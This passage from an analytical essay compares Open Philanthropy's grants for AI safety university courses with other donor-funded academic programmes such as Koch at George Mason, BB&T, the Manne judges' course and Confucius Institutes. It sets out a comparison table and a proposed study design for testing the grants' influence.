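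Researchers could still adapt the method to AI safety courses. They would need to compare courses on the same subject from the same year, and raters who did not know which courses had grants could judge where each required reading stood on AI risk. A better version would follow the same teachers over time, as the study of judges did. Daniel Brown's alignment course at Utah predates its grant, so researchers could start by comparing his reading lists from before and after it. Open Philanthropy also knows which applicants it turned down. If the rejected applicants' courses changed in the same way as the funded ones, the grants were probably not responsible.

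### The EA-funded courses beside the others

| Case | Say in hiring | Say in content | Secrecy | Scale | When the terms became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy course grants | None known | Chose topics and saw outlines in advance | General terms public | About $850,000 for 17 grantees | Public from the start |
| Koch at Florida State, 2008 | Its board decided whom to fund | New courses and programmes | Little publicity until 2011 | Up to $6.6m | Faculty inquiry, then new terms |
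| Koch at George Mason | Two of five committee seats | Boards reviewed professors' performance | University resisted release for years | About $100m in ten years | President's admission, then new rules |
| BB&T at Florida State | Named the programme's first directors | Required Ayn Rand | Conditions in a separate letter | $3m | Public criticism; effect on courses unclear |
| Manne course for judges | None known | Organiser chose topics and speakers | Press reported the funding by 1980 | 40% of federal judges by 1990 | Controversy, but it ran until 1998 |
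| Hewlett and Omidyar | None known | Chose the theme | Announced publicly | Over $40m | Aim public from the start |
| CORE Econ | None known | Economists wrote a shared textbook | Textbook free online | Universities in many countries | Not applicable |
| Confucius Institutes | China usually supplied teachers | China usually supplied materials | Confidentiality clauses common | About 100 US campuses | Nearly all US institutes closed |
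| Facebook in Munich | Officially none | Officially none | Gift announced publicly | $7.5m over five years | Criticism from the start |

Comparing the course grants with Koch's early agreements or BB&T's gift is mostly unfair to Open Philanthropy. Its published terms gave it no vote on appointments and no power to require that a book be taught, and it did not ask universities to hire people who shared its aims. Its grants were also far smaller and usually paid for one course per university, so no department came to depend on them. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was closer to George Mason in scale and dependence on donors, but it closed despite its main donor's funding.

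The Hewlett and Omidyar grants and the course for judges are much closer matches. Hewlett and Omidyar also had a declared view of the world and picked subjects that might help it spread. Manne's donors had found a subject and a teacher likely to move judges in a direction they welcomed, so they did not need to dictate rulings or rig the reading list. Open Philanthropy similarly looked for academics who wanted to teach about the risks it cared about. If its courses changed what students did, the choice of subject and teacher was probably the reason.

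The student programmes resemble the Koch network more than the courses do. Koch also funds the Institute for Humane Studies, which recruits students and faculty to promote libertarian ideas. The 2013 agreement at Florida State treated a student economics club as integral to its objectives. A student who wants to join a movement may welcome such a club, whether the movement is for free markets or against dangerous AI, but the same concerns about recruiting apply to both.

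George Mason is also a reason for caution about unpublished agreements. For years its president denied, sincerely or not, that donors had any say in hiring, until a lawsuit brought out its donor agreements. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has published its general terms for course grants, and nothing suggests that its signed agreements contain anything worse. It could remove the remaining doubt by publishing those agreements too, as Koch's foundation now does for its largest grants.
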